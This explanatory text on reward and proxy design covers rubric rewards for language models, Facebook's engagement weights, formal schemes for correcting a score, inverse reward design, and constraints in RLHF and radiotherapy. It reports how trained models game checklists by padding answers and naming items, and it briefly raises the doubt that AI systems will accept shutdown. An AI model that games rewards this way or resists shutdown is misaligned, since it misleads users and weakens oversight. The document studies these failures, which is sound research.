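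The improvement in medicine may be partly due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in only one setting, a 4-billion-parameter medical model with half the criteria hidden. Claude's average score was 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 when no criteria were hidden. The 7-point improvement in science is harder to explain by variation of this size.

Hiding too many criteria can also lower a model's score. With about 60% hidden, the larger medical model scored 27.7, slightly worse than with none hidden. Yang and colleagues suspect that the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes a good answer. They also tested giving more weight to criteria on which the model's answers differ most, but this scored even lower, at 27.0.

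Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one can still reward a trick while another is hidden. If three criteria say almost the same thing, hiding each independently with probability one half removes all three only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues therefore tried hiding similar criteria together, so that all three disappear half the time. In their main comparisons, this raised Claude's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain came from the repeated setting, but in the other pair of runs there, hiding criteria separately worked better.

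Both judges marked the test answers against checklists, so the gap between their scores shows only how differently they applied the criteria. If those checklists also omitted something important, both Claude's and GPT-4o-mini's scores could fail to reflect it.

### When easy criteria pay for an essential one

In the fever example, the long answer loses 3 points by omitting the urgent advice but gains 4 from the three easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that letting some criteria make up for others in this way is a basic weakness of weighted sums. The points for a criterion don't depend on how hard it is to meet, so a model can raise its reward with the least effort by meeting the easy ones.

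The proposed remedy is to group criteria that belong together and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose the first two criteria in the fever example form a group about urgency, worth 6 points, and the other three form a group about care at home, worth 4. The short answer still scores 0.6, but the long one drops to 0.4 because asking the baby's age earns nothing without the urgent advice. The value of each criterion now depends on whether the answer meets the rest of its group. Learning to give the urgent advice adds an average of 6 × 0.5 = 3 points if the model asks the baby's age in half of its answers, and 6 points if it always asks.

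The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and medical checklists from RubricHub. Coverage is the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case. Appropriateness is its score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Neither set appeared in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on both sets. The results for trained models are averages over three runs.

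| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria × 3 | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups, rewritten | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 |
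| Rewritten groups plus the same criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Training on the weighted sum improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the resulting model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. The model trained with rewritten groups used about 5,300 characters and met both. The rewritten groups also had failure clauses, which cancelled all credit for a group if, for example, the answer delayed urgent care.

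Tripling the weights of critical criteria did not help, as one would expect if about 30 criteria leave plenty of easy points. Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The all-or-nothing rule is probably not essential, because an overall score for the whole checklist worked about as well as the rewritten groups. With both methods, meeting a criterion no longer earns a fixed number of points by itself.

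Grouping does not fully remove compensation, because the reward still adds up the groups. Every trained model in the table is still less appropriate than the untrained one, and even with rewritten groups, answers are about three times as long as before training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents compensation as an alternative to Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the checklists leave out important faults. Its results support both explanations. Adding one criterion, requiring the model to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness under the weighted sum by 8.2 points. Grouping with the original wording raised it by 8.9 points, and combining the new criterion with rewritten groups raised it by 17.1. The new criterion had an advantage in this comparison because it closely resembles what the physicians' criteria test. But a checklist that omits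 something so important is incomplete, however its points are combined.

The checklists also appear to have been useful when the model did not maximise them directly. A related data set paired each question with whichever of six sample answers had the highest checklist score. A model trained to imitate these answers scored 66.3 on appropriateness, higher than before training, and matched the rewritten groups on HealthBench's detailed criteria. Part of this gain may come from the quality of the models that wrote the sample answers. The imitating model also got worse at medical and science exam questions.

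Designers can look for compensation before training. In 300 medical cases, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the weighted sum changed. Naming a checklist item without explaining it raised the score by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. With rewritten groups, naming an item raised the score by 2.2 points and deleting the advice lowered it by 2.2. The groups therefore removed most of the reward for naming items without explaining them, but still barely penalised deleting the key advice.

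The effect also depends on the subject. On a set of four general criteria, training with a weighted sum reduced appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Grouping the original criteria helped only a little in science, and the rewritten groups did better.

### Stronger judges that disagree

The estimated harm varies with the judge. On the physicians' criteria, the weighted sum lowered the medical model's score by 28 points when judged by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 19 by GPT-5.6-luna and 8 by a model from the same family as the training judge. The score fell under all three judges, so one judge's bias is unlikely to have produced the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's judgements also matched physicians' nearly as well as physicians' matched each other's (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement).

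Without a checklist, the judges could reach opposite conclusions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two of them compare science answers from the untrained model with those from the model trained on a weighted sum. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90.3%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and only DeepSeek-V4-Pro considered the extra material worth the length. Adding a third judge to settle the disagreement would not establish how much extra reading the people who asked the questions would accept for a more complete answer.

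## Correcting the weights after seeing the results

Designers often learn what is wrong with a score only after something has maximised it. They can then change the weights and try again, as the driving teams did between training runs. Facebook did this for years with the score behind its News Feed, the stream of posts people see when they open the site. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to the US Congress in 2021.

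### What Facebook added up

In January 2018, Mosseri announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook's feed would favour posts that start conversations between people, by predicting which posts each person might want to interact with. Facebook staff measured success with a score called "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN report on the documents, gives the weights for the first half of 2018.

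| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as love, haha or angry | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least roughly five different words. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Other reports of the documents differ slightly. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, lists some event replies at 5 points and others at 30.

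Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. Hagey and Horwitz found a second motive in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were writing fewer original posts, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and learned that who gave the feedback mattered more than what form it took. They also analysed experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. Metz reports that both kinds of evidence went into the final scale. The weights therefore partly reflected how well an interaction kept people posting, which is useful to Facebook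 but different from how meaningful the interaction is. Many survey respondents also cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added got the same weight as a thoughtful comment.

Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that the surveys seemed limited because they did not ask about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the score was based on a significant amount of research and that the company had tested it at three strengths on some users before launch. She added that likes, comments and shares had also counted towards ranking before 2018.

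### What the score rewarded

The change did much of what Facebook wanted for its business. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests from August 2018 it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. They say time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz quotes an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the feed among the things that rose. The effects also varied by country. In April 2018 staff found that the score was reducing daily use on Android phones in India, and by September Facebook was mixing more video into the feed in 11 countries.

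When Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest. His example was a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and had its own reasons to complain, but a Facebook researcher then found the same pattern at 13 other popular publishers, where posts with more negative comments got more clicks.

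Political parties adapted as well. One Polish party told Facebook that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. This is an adversarial response to a measure, but the parties didn't have to break rules or fake comments. They wrote posts that people really argued about, and the score didn't measure whether those arguments benefited anyone.

In a November 2019 memo, a Facebook researcher reported that shares and the angry and haha reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon* quotes this memo and another from that December, which pointed out that people who comment on a post to express dislike don't realise they will get more posts like it.

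### Cutting the weight on anger

Facebook reduced the weight on the angry reaction in steps from an initial 5 points, the same as the other reaction emojis. CBS News cites a January 2020 memo that lowered it to 1.5, and reports that it reached zero in September 2020. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, a critique of the Washington Post's coverage, adds an earlier cut to 4 in 2018. The 2018 cut is hard to reconcile with a December 2019 note, quoted by Metz, according to which all reactions still had the same weight.

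Three invented posts show what such cuts can do. The table keeps every other weight at its 2018 value and ignores the multipliers for closeness.

| Post | Angry = 5 | Angry = 1.5 | Angry = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby photo: 150 likes, 40 loves, 10 long comments | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| Political attack: 50 likes, 80 angry reactions, 10 long comments | 750 | 470 | 350 |
| Political attack with a row: 50 likes, 80 angry reactions, 25 long comments | 1,200 | 920 | 800 |

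The cut to 1.5 puts the baby photo above the first political post. But the second political post stays on top even when angry reactions earn nothing, because furious comments earn 30 points each. A publisher who notices the change can aim for comments instead.

Staff did not choose zero based on measurements alone. According to Metz, the July 2020 proposal records that they had asked the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. The same round of changes was meant to filter out deleted and single-character comments and change the weights of the other reactions. Techdirt reports that by the end of the year, love and sad were worth 2 points each, and haha and wow were worth 1.5 each.

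Once the angry reaction had a weight of zero, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. Nieman Lab (2021), which summarises the Washington Post's report, concludes that there had been no trade-off. It gives no figures for how much each kind of content fell, and several changes were planned for the same weeks, so the new weight may not explain the whole improvement. Still, the result undermines the main argument for keeping the weight, which was that lowering it would reduce engagement.

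Facebook was slower to change a larger part of the formula. "Downstream MSI" raised a post's rank if the company's models predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Early tests of removing this boost reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook removed it for political and health posts in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other content. By her account, Zuckerberg was willing to test it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

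That condition makes a faulty score very hard to repair. If arguments inflate MSI, almost any change that reduces arguments will also reduce MSI, and more effective changes will look worse. To tell whether a correction helped, a company needs other evidence, such as the surveys in which users said their feeds had got worse.

### Halving a billion

Facebook also tried penalising particular posts without changing the weighted sum. If its systems classified a post as harmful, they cut its score by 50% to 90%. This works when scores are close together. A typical post scored a few hundred points, so one that fell from 300 to 150 would rank below most competing posts.

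But the sum had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as much as a billion. Even with its score halved, such a post would still have more than a million times the typical score. To bring it down to 300 points, Facebook would have had to halve its score 22 times, or cut it by 90% seven times. Nieman Lab quotes one employee as writing, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

Multipliers help explain how scores could get so far apart. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, another summary of the Post's reporting, says Facebook gave live video up to 600 times the weight of other posts until the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, then capped the multiplier at 60. A post that would otherwise score 300 gets 180,000 with a multiplier of 600, and a 90% penalty leaves it with 18,000. With a multiplier of 60, the same penalty leaves 1,800, still six times the typical score.

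Capping the total score before applying the penalty would work better than taking its logarithm. Halving the logarithm has the same effect as taking the square root of the score, so a post with a billion points would still count as having about 32,000. With a cap of 500 points, halving the score of even the most popular harmful post would leave it with 250, below a typical post. However, all posts above 500 would tie, so Facebook would need another way to order them.

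### Disputes about the evidence

Techdirt objects that the Post's headline, "Five points for anger, one for a 'like'", suggests the company deliberately promoted rage. All five new emojis got the same weight, on the reasonable theory that choosing one takes more effort than pressing "like". Techdirt also complains that the Post put the later corrections far down the article. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, adds that people used love 25 to 30 times as often as angry, so love had far more influence on which posts spread.

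Both criticisms are fair about Facebook's intentions, but they do less to show that the weight was harmless. Its effect on misinformation depends on how many points misleading posts gained, and angry reactions were concentrated on those posts. Love reactions earned more points across the whole site, but mostly for other posts. Weighting every emoji equally assumes that an angry reaction is as good a sign of a meaningful interaction as a loving one, which Facebook's own research contradicted.

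A former member of Facebook's integrity team, interviewed in Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*, said that many of the documents are casual posts by employees who had no part in the decisions and sometimes knew little about the subject. This is a reason for some caution, more about staff remarks on the future of democracy than about the tables of weights.

Facebook said publicly that a ranking change is not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before the company existed. Lars Backstrom, its vice president of engineering, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company has a team to find them. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less weight on how likely someone is to comment on or share political content. Backstrom said that on sensitive subjects such as politics,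 the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025), which draws on nearly a decade of data about how users reacted to news, suggests that such changes had large effects. According to the paper, the effect of any one change is hard to isolate because Facebook often introduces changes gradually and around elections or other major events, and because users change their behaviour in response, which alters what the algorithm recommends. A feed with less news is not necessarily better, since careful reporting can disappear along with the outrage.

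Engagement remains central to the system. Meta's public description, *Facebook Feed AI system*, says that its models help select the content people are most likely to engage with. Users can now press "Show more" or "Show less", which expresses what they want more directly than an angry comment does. However, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, this changes the scores of similar posts only temporarily.

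### When repeated correction is guaranteed to help

Facebook changed its weights without any assurance that the next version would be better. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell work out what such an assurance would require by extending their model of omitted attributes. In the extended model, a person reviews the results so far at regular intervals and keeps the score, replaces it or switches the optimiser off.

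Without further assumptions, the only safe choice is to switch the optimiser off at once, since a recommender could eliminate diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimiser, which reduces an attribute outside the score only as much as it must to free resources for those in the score.

The designer then has to choose which attributes to include in the score. If it can hold J attributes, it should contain the J with the highest sensitivities, where sensitivity is the utility currently gained per unit of resources spent on an attribute. To combine them, the designer takes the true utility function and fixes all the other attributes at their current values. By Theorem 3, if an efficient optimiser stays close enough to the current state, any higher-scoring state it can reach also has a higher true utility.

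The reason is that every field in the score has a higher sensitivity than every attribute outside it, so each unit of resources the optimiser moves gains more utility where it arrives than it loses where it came from. In the recommender with four attributes, for example, revenue and engagement quality start with about three times the sensitivity of diversity and well-being. Sensitivities change as the optimiser moves, but the resulting error grows with the square of the distance while the gain grows in proportion to it, so the gain is larger over short distances.

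This is also why the optimiser must move slowly enough to stay within the region where the guarantee holds until the next check. Suppose a check finds revenue and engagement quality at 4.5 each, and diversity and well-being at 5.45 each. The sensitivities are 0.11 and 0.09, so the score still has the right fields, and the true total is 19.9. If revenue and engagement quality each rise by 1 point before the next check, the total passes its peak of 20 and returns to 19.9, which does little harm. If the optimiser is two and a half times as fast, they reach 7 and the total drops to 16, below the 17 it started from, even though the designer followed the rule correctly.

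The scheme can also get stuck short of the best outcome. Suppose revenue, engagement quality and diversity are all at 4 and well-being is at 7.2, for a total of 19.2. These three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, but the score can include only two. If it includes revenue and engagement quality, the optimiser may take resources from diversity, which is just as valuable, instead of from well-being, and the guarantee no longer applies.

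Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's solution to this requires an optimiser that can leave everything outside the score unchanged. In each round, the designer puts the most and least sensitive attributes into the score together. In the example, a first round with diversity and well-being brings both to 5.83 and the total to 19.7. A second round balances revenue and diversity at 5 each, and a third does the same for engagement quality and well-being, which brings the total to its maximum of 20. They prove that this procedure converges to the best feasible state if returns diminish and costs rise in a suitably smooth way.

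By this model's standards, Facebook's checks were much too slow. Publishers and parties had changed what they posted within about a year of the launch, but Facebook took more than two and a half years to cut the weight on the angry reaction to zero.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth objects that people use proxies because they lack the measurements this scheme needs. Different attributes enter the score at different times, so the designer must be able to measure all of them, including community well-being. Calculating a sensitivity also requires knowing how much true utility changes with each attribute. Someone who knew all this could have put every attribute into the score from the start. In the version that converges to the best state, it is also hard to check that an optimiser has left an unmeasured attribute alone.

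The objection is strongest against the exact scheme. Theorem 3 requires only the order of the sensitivities, not their values, and people sometimes know the order without measurement. A designer who sees a feed full of quarrels can reasonably judge that a little more civility is worth more than a little more engagement. But someone must still build a measure of civility into the score, and it has to keep tracking civility once publishers start optimising for it.

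Neth's own proposal requires less of the designer, who only needs to be able to tell whether things are getting better or worse. The designer builds the best proxy available, lets the optimiser work, and stops it if true utility starts to fall, then looks for a better proxy and starts again. This limits the damage if people notice the fall in time, but Neth does not promise that it will reach the best outcome or even improve on the starting point, since utility may fall as soon as optimisation begins.

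Noticing late can mean a large loss, because in the recommender the true total falls faster and faster once it has passed its peak. Neth mentions delayed effects as one of several difficulties. Another is that true utility may fall for reasons unrelated to the optimiser, which may even be helping while something else does more harm.

Facebook's defence shows how hard this can be to settle. Users said in 2018 that their feeds were getting worse, which is the kind of signal Neth's rule relies on. But daily use was rising, and the company could point out that political divisions had been growing for decades. An institution may also have reasons to continue after it has seen the harm, as Zuckerberg's condition about MSI suggests. With AI systems, it is also uncertain whether they will let people switch them off. Neth thinks this problem is easier than finding the right proxy for every situation,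 though far from solved.

### Treating the weights as evidence

Both schemes act only after something has gone wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to act earlier. It treats a designer's weights as evidence about the goal, but only in the situations the designer had in mind. In unfamiliar situations, a system should be unsure what the designer wanted.

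They assume that designers tend to pick weights that produce good behaviour in the environment they are thinking about. If w stands for a possible set of true weights, the probability that the designer would write down a particular proxy is proportional to

e^(β × V(w))

where V(w) is the true reward, according to w, of the behaviour that the proxy produces in that environment. A large β describes a careful designer. Bayes' rule then turns the designer's choice into probabilities for the different possible true weights.

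Suppose a robot loses 1 point for each square of dirt it crosses. In the designer's test area, it can cross six squares of dirt or four squares of grass, and the designer's weights send it over the dirt. If the true penalty for grass is 2 points a square, the dirt route is better because it loses 6 points and the grass route loses 8. If the penalty is 1 point, the grass route is better because it loses only 4. With β = 1, a designer choosing between weights that lead to one route or the other would choose the dirt route with probability 88% in the first case and 12% in the second. If the robot initially treated the two penalties as equally likely, it should now be 88% sure that the penalty for grass is 2 points.

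The test area contains no lava, so both routes are equally good whatever the penalty for lava. The designer's weights therefore provide no information about lava, even if the designer happened to leave its penalty at zero. Suppose the robot considers penalties of 0, 1 and 10 per square equally likely, and later has to choose between eight squares of dirt and a short cut with two squares of dirt and two of lava. If the robot took the designer's weights literally, the penalty would be 2 points for the short cut and 8 for the long way. But the short cut's expected penalty is 9.3, and its worst-case penalty is 22, so the robot goes the long way.

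Hadfield-Menell and Milli's team judged plans by their worst case across a sample of plausible weights. In simulated worlds of this kind, robots that literally followed the designer's reward often crossed the lava, while those using inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The approach also worked, though less well, when the robots had to infer the terrain from indirect observations.

One drawback of this caution is that the robot would avoid a new paved road for the same reason it avoids lava. The method also takes a lot of computation. To judge how informative the designer's choice was, the robot has to work out what behaviour many other weights would have produced, which the paper does with approximations. More fundamentally, the robot needs some field that distinguishes lava from dirt.

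That last requirement would have limited its use at Facebook. The staff who set the weights in late 2017 were thinking of the posts people were writing at the time. A post designed to start a row was, like the lava, something they had not considered. A system given only counts of likes, reactions and comments might have mistaken such a post for a lively conversation. It would have had more reason to doubt a score near a billion, because Facebook could not have learned what such a score meant from surveys of ordinary interactions.

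Later research has mostly tried to get more evidence from the designer. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let designers write a separate reward for each environment and then infer one true reward that explains them all. Designers therefore don't have to find a single set of weights that works everywhere. In user studies with grid worlds and a robot arm, people found this quicker and easier and got better results. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the system asks the designer to choose between possible rewards, picking the questions whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most.

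*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) searches for environments in which the current reward is likely to fail and shows them to the designer during development. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments faster than waiting for failures to appear. The designer still has to recognise the failures, which is easier when a car cuts across another lane than when a feed slowly makes people angrier.

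## Constraints in place of weights

Constraints are useful when a designer knows how varied a feed has to be but can't say how many clicks would make up for less variety. In the most common form, the optimiser maximises one proxy while keeping the others above a floor or below a ceiling. In the example of the three buses, requiring a score of at least 3 on both comfort and range selected the compromise.

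Some designers rank the fields instead. Under a strict priority (lexicographic) order, the optimiser raises the first field as far as it can, then raises the second without giving up any of the first, and so on. The result can be as lopsided as with a linear sum, because the smallest gain in the first field outweighs any loss in the second. With comfort first, the company would buy the bus with no range. Other designers use a penalty that is zero while a limit holds and grows once the optimiser breaks it.

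*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues for training language models with constraints or strict priorities, because in a weighted sum a high enough helpfulness score can offset a severe breach of safety.

### How a limit becomes a weight

Take two attributes of the recommender system, revenue x and diversity y, and suppose limited resources require x² + y² ≤ 100. If the designer wants as much revenue as possible with diversity of at least 6, the solution is a revenue of 8 and a diversity of 6.

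Software can rarely read off the answer like this. A standard method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, replaces the limit with an adjustable weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximises

x + λ(y − 6)

The method starts with λ = 0 and finds the best outcome for that value. If diversity is below the floor, the method raises λ in proportion to the shortfall, and if diversity is above the floor, it lowers λ, though never below zero. It then searches again with the new weight. In this table, each round adds a tenth of the shortfall to λ.

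| Round | λ | Revenue | Diversity | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 8.57 | 5.14 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 8.25 | 5.65 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 8.11 | 5.84 | 0.16 |
| eventually | 0.75 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

The final multiplier is the rate at which revenue falls as the diversity floor rises. Raising the floor from 6 to 6.1 would reduce revenue by about 0.076 points, or roughly 0.75 per point of diversity.

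A fixed weight of 0.75 on diversity would have given the same result, but the two methods differ when conditions change. If users have less time, so that the squares can add up to only 64, the fixed weight gives a revenue of 6.4 and a diversity of 4.8. With the floor, diversity stays at 6, revenue drops to 5.3, and the multiplier rises to 1.13. Designers can therefore use a weight if they know how much revenue a unit of diversity is worth, or a floor if they know how much diversity they need.

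*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) trains language models with a fixed penalty that applies only when a limit is exceeded. The next table compares an ordinary weight on diversity with a penalty for each point below the floor, again with a total of 100.

| Points per unit of diversity | Ordinary weight: revenue, diversity | Penalty below 6: revenue, diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.9, 4.5 | 8.9, 4.5 |
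| 0.75 | 8, 6 | 8, 6 |
| 5 | 2.0, 9.8 | 8, 6 |

The penalty only has to be steep enough, whereas an ordinary weight that is too large sacrifices most of the revenue. The penalty must be steep from the first point of shortfall. If it grows with the square of the shortfall instead, a small breach adds almost no penalty, so the optimiser will always break the limit slightly.

### Answers that no fixed weights give

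In convex problems like this one, where mixtures of feasible outcomes are also feasible and returns are constant or diminishing, a suitable multiplier nearly always exists. Using it as a fixed weight gives the constrained answer the highest score, but other outcomes may tie with it. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a small example.

An agent starts each round on the left or on the right. On the right, it has no choice to make and earns 1 point on each of two rewards. On the left, it can stay, which earns nothing, or move, which adds 1 to the first reward and subtracts 1 from the second. The designer wants to maximise the first reward while keeping the average of the second at 0 or above.

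Suppose the agent starts on the left three times out of four. If it always moves, the second reward averages −0.5, which breaks the limit. If it never moves, the limit holds but the first reward averages only 0.25. The best policy within the limit is to move a third of the time, which brings the average first reward to 0.5 and the average second reward to 0. No fixed weight on the second reward makes this the only best policy. Always moving scores highest if the weight is below 1, never moving scores highest if it is above 1, and all policies tie if it is exactly 1.

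An adjustable multiplier would swing around 1, and the agent would switch between always moving and never moving. Its average behaviour over training can be right even if its behaviour at any one moment is wrong. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* raises this as a practical problem, since the guarantees for such methods hold only on average, and developers can't average the successive versions of a large language model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) is about a variant in which the final policy converges.

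*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that some goals cannot be expressed by any fixed reward, and the problems it studies include constrained ones. Still, a policy that depends on chance can be hard to accept. Szepesvári points out that customers of a website, or people who share the road with a self-driving car, may reasonably ask why chance determined what happened to them.

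### Planning a course of radiotherapy

Doctors who treat cancer with radiation face the same choice between weights and limits. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), the machine divides each beam into many small beams, and software chooses their strengths. The tumour needs a high dose, and nearby organs should get as little as possible. According to *Personalized treatment planning with a model of radiation therapy outcomes*, planners most often combine these objectives in a weighted sum and adjust the weights by trial and error.

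*Superiorization of projection algorithms for linearly constrained inverse radiotherapy treatment planning* gives an example with three regions. The target should get between 59 and 61 Gy and has a weight of 1,000. The core should stay below 20 Gy and has a weight of 100, and the rest of the body should stay below 30 Gy and has a weight of 30.

Now suppose, as an invented complication, that the target and the core are so close together that no plan can satisfy both. However the software sets the beams, the target's shortfall and the core's excess add up to 11 Gy. The result then depends on the form of the score:

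| Method | Dose to target | Dose to core |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted squares of shortfall and excess | 58 Gy | 30 Gy |
| Hard ceiling on the core | 48 Gy | 20 Gy |
| Strict priority for the target | 59 Gy | 31 Gy |
| Hard limits on both | no plan | no plan |

Minimising the weighted sum breaches both limits, because squaring keeps the penalty for small breaches low. With the target at 58 Gy and the core at 30 Gy, a slightly lower dose would add as much to the target's penalty as it took off the core's. The hard ceiling protects the core, but the target may then receive too little dose to kill the tumour.

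Some planning systems combine constraints with ranked objectives. *Fully automated VMAT treatment planning for advanced-stage NSCLC patients* used one such system, Erasmus-iCycle, for lung cancer. The system works from a "wishlist" of hard constraints that no plan may violate, followed by objectives in order of priority, generally starting with tumour coverage. *Comprehensive dosimetric and clinical evaluation of lexicographic optimization-based planning for cervical cancer* describes a similar approach, which spares each organ as far as possible without reducing the dose to the target.

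Planners also have to decide how tight each limit should be. *Voxel-based automatic multi-criteria optimization for intensity modulated radiation therapy* notes that limits that are too tight make it hard for the software to find a satisfactory plan, while limits that are too loose may make the plan worse than necessary. The second problem arises because a ceiling doesn't reward doses well below it. If an organ has a ceiling of 24 Gy and no other objective, the software treats a dose of 23.9 Gy as no worse than one of 10 Gy. The software in that paper therefore adjusts the less important limits automatically and keeps the hard ones fixed.

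### Tissue that no objective mentions

Suppose a tumour needs 60 Gy, which can reach it through a salivary gland, the spinal cord or the back of the scalp. If the score penalises only the dose to the gland and the cord, the plan with the best score sends all 60 Gy through the scalp. Real plans are less extreme, partly because they use many angles and often limit the dose to the rest of the body. But radiation that avoids one organ on its way to the tumour usually has to pass through something else. The case report *A Unique Complication Associated with Concurrent Chemoradiation* calls the extra radiation outside the target "dose dumping".

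*Parotid-sparing intensity modulated versus conventional radiotherapy in head and neck cancer (PARSPORT)* (Nutting, Morden and colleagues, 2011) reports a British trial that measured both the benefit and a possible drawback of sparing the parotid glands, which produce saliva. The trial randomly assigned 94 patients with throat cancer to conventional radiotherapy or to intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT) that spared these glands. The planning limit for the gland on the side away from the tumour was a mean dose below 24 Gy.

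| | Conventional | Gland-sparing IMRT |
|---|---|---|
| Median dose to the opposite gland | 61.0 Gy | 25.4 Gy |
| Persistent dry mouth after one year | 74% | 38% |
| Persistent dry mouth after two years | 83% | 29% |
| Moderate or worse fatigue during or soon after treatment | 41% | 74% |

The limit worked well, although at least half of the patients in the IMRT group exceeded it. Fatigue was also much more common in this group than under conventional treatment. The back of the skull, which holds the cerebellum and the brainstem, received 20 to 30 Gy under IMRT and about 6 Gy under conventional treatment. The higher dose may explain the fatigue, though the trial was not designed to find its cause. A general limit of 30 Gy on the rest of the body, as in the three-region example, would have allowed this dose.

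The patients benefited on balance. Their quality of life improved, and after two years Nutting and colleagues found no significant differences in other late side effects, tumour control or survival, though the trial was too small to detect modest differences.

*Beam Path Toxicities to Non-Target Structures During Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy* reports on 160 patients at an American cancer centre. After IMRT, 40% lost hair at the back of the scalp and 30% had headaches. The researchers conclude that reducing the dose to specified organs increases the dose to others along the beams' path, and can cause side effects that were uncommon with older methods. They also estimate the doses above which some side effects became more likely, such as 30 Gy for hair loss, which planners could use as new limits.

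Lists of protected organs have grown in this way. A specialist interviewed in Applied Radiation Oncology's *Technology Trends* recalls that planners in 1997 focused on a few structures, such as the spinal cord and the parotid glands. She says her team now spares 30. *Human-like intelligent automatic treatment planning of head and neck cancer radiation therapy* uses 26 planning structures, including the targets.

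Constraints are easier to add in radiotherapy than in many other fields because the software calculates the dose everywhere in the body. Once doctors notice that an organ is being harmed, they can limit its dose without inventing a new measurement. By contrast, designers of a recommender who notice that community well-being is declining still have no way of measuring it.

### Holding each reward where it still helps

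Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, applied constraints to an early language model, GPT-2. They used two rewards to train it to continue everyday conversations. One measured how closely the wording of a reply matched what a person had said at that point. The other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As the goal, they used an average of other measures of the text's quality and variety, because human ratings would have been expensive.

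When the researchers trained the model on either reward alone, the goal measure rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which it starts to fall that reward's proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points, so they found it by fitting a surface to the results of ten training runs and taking the highest point.

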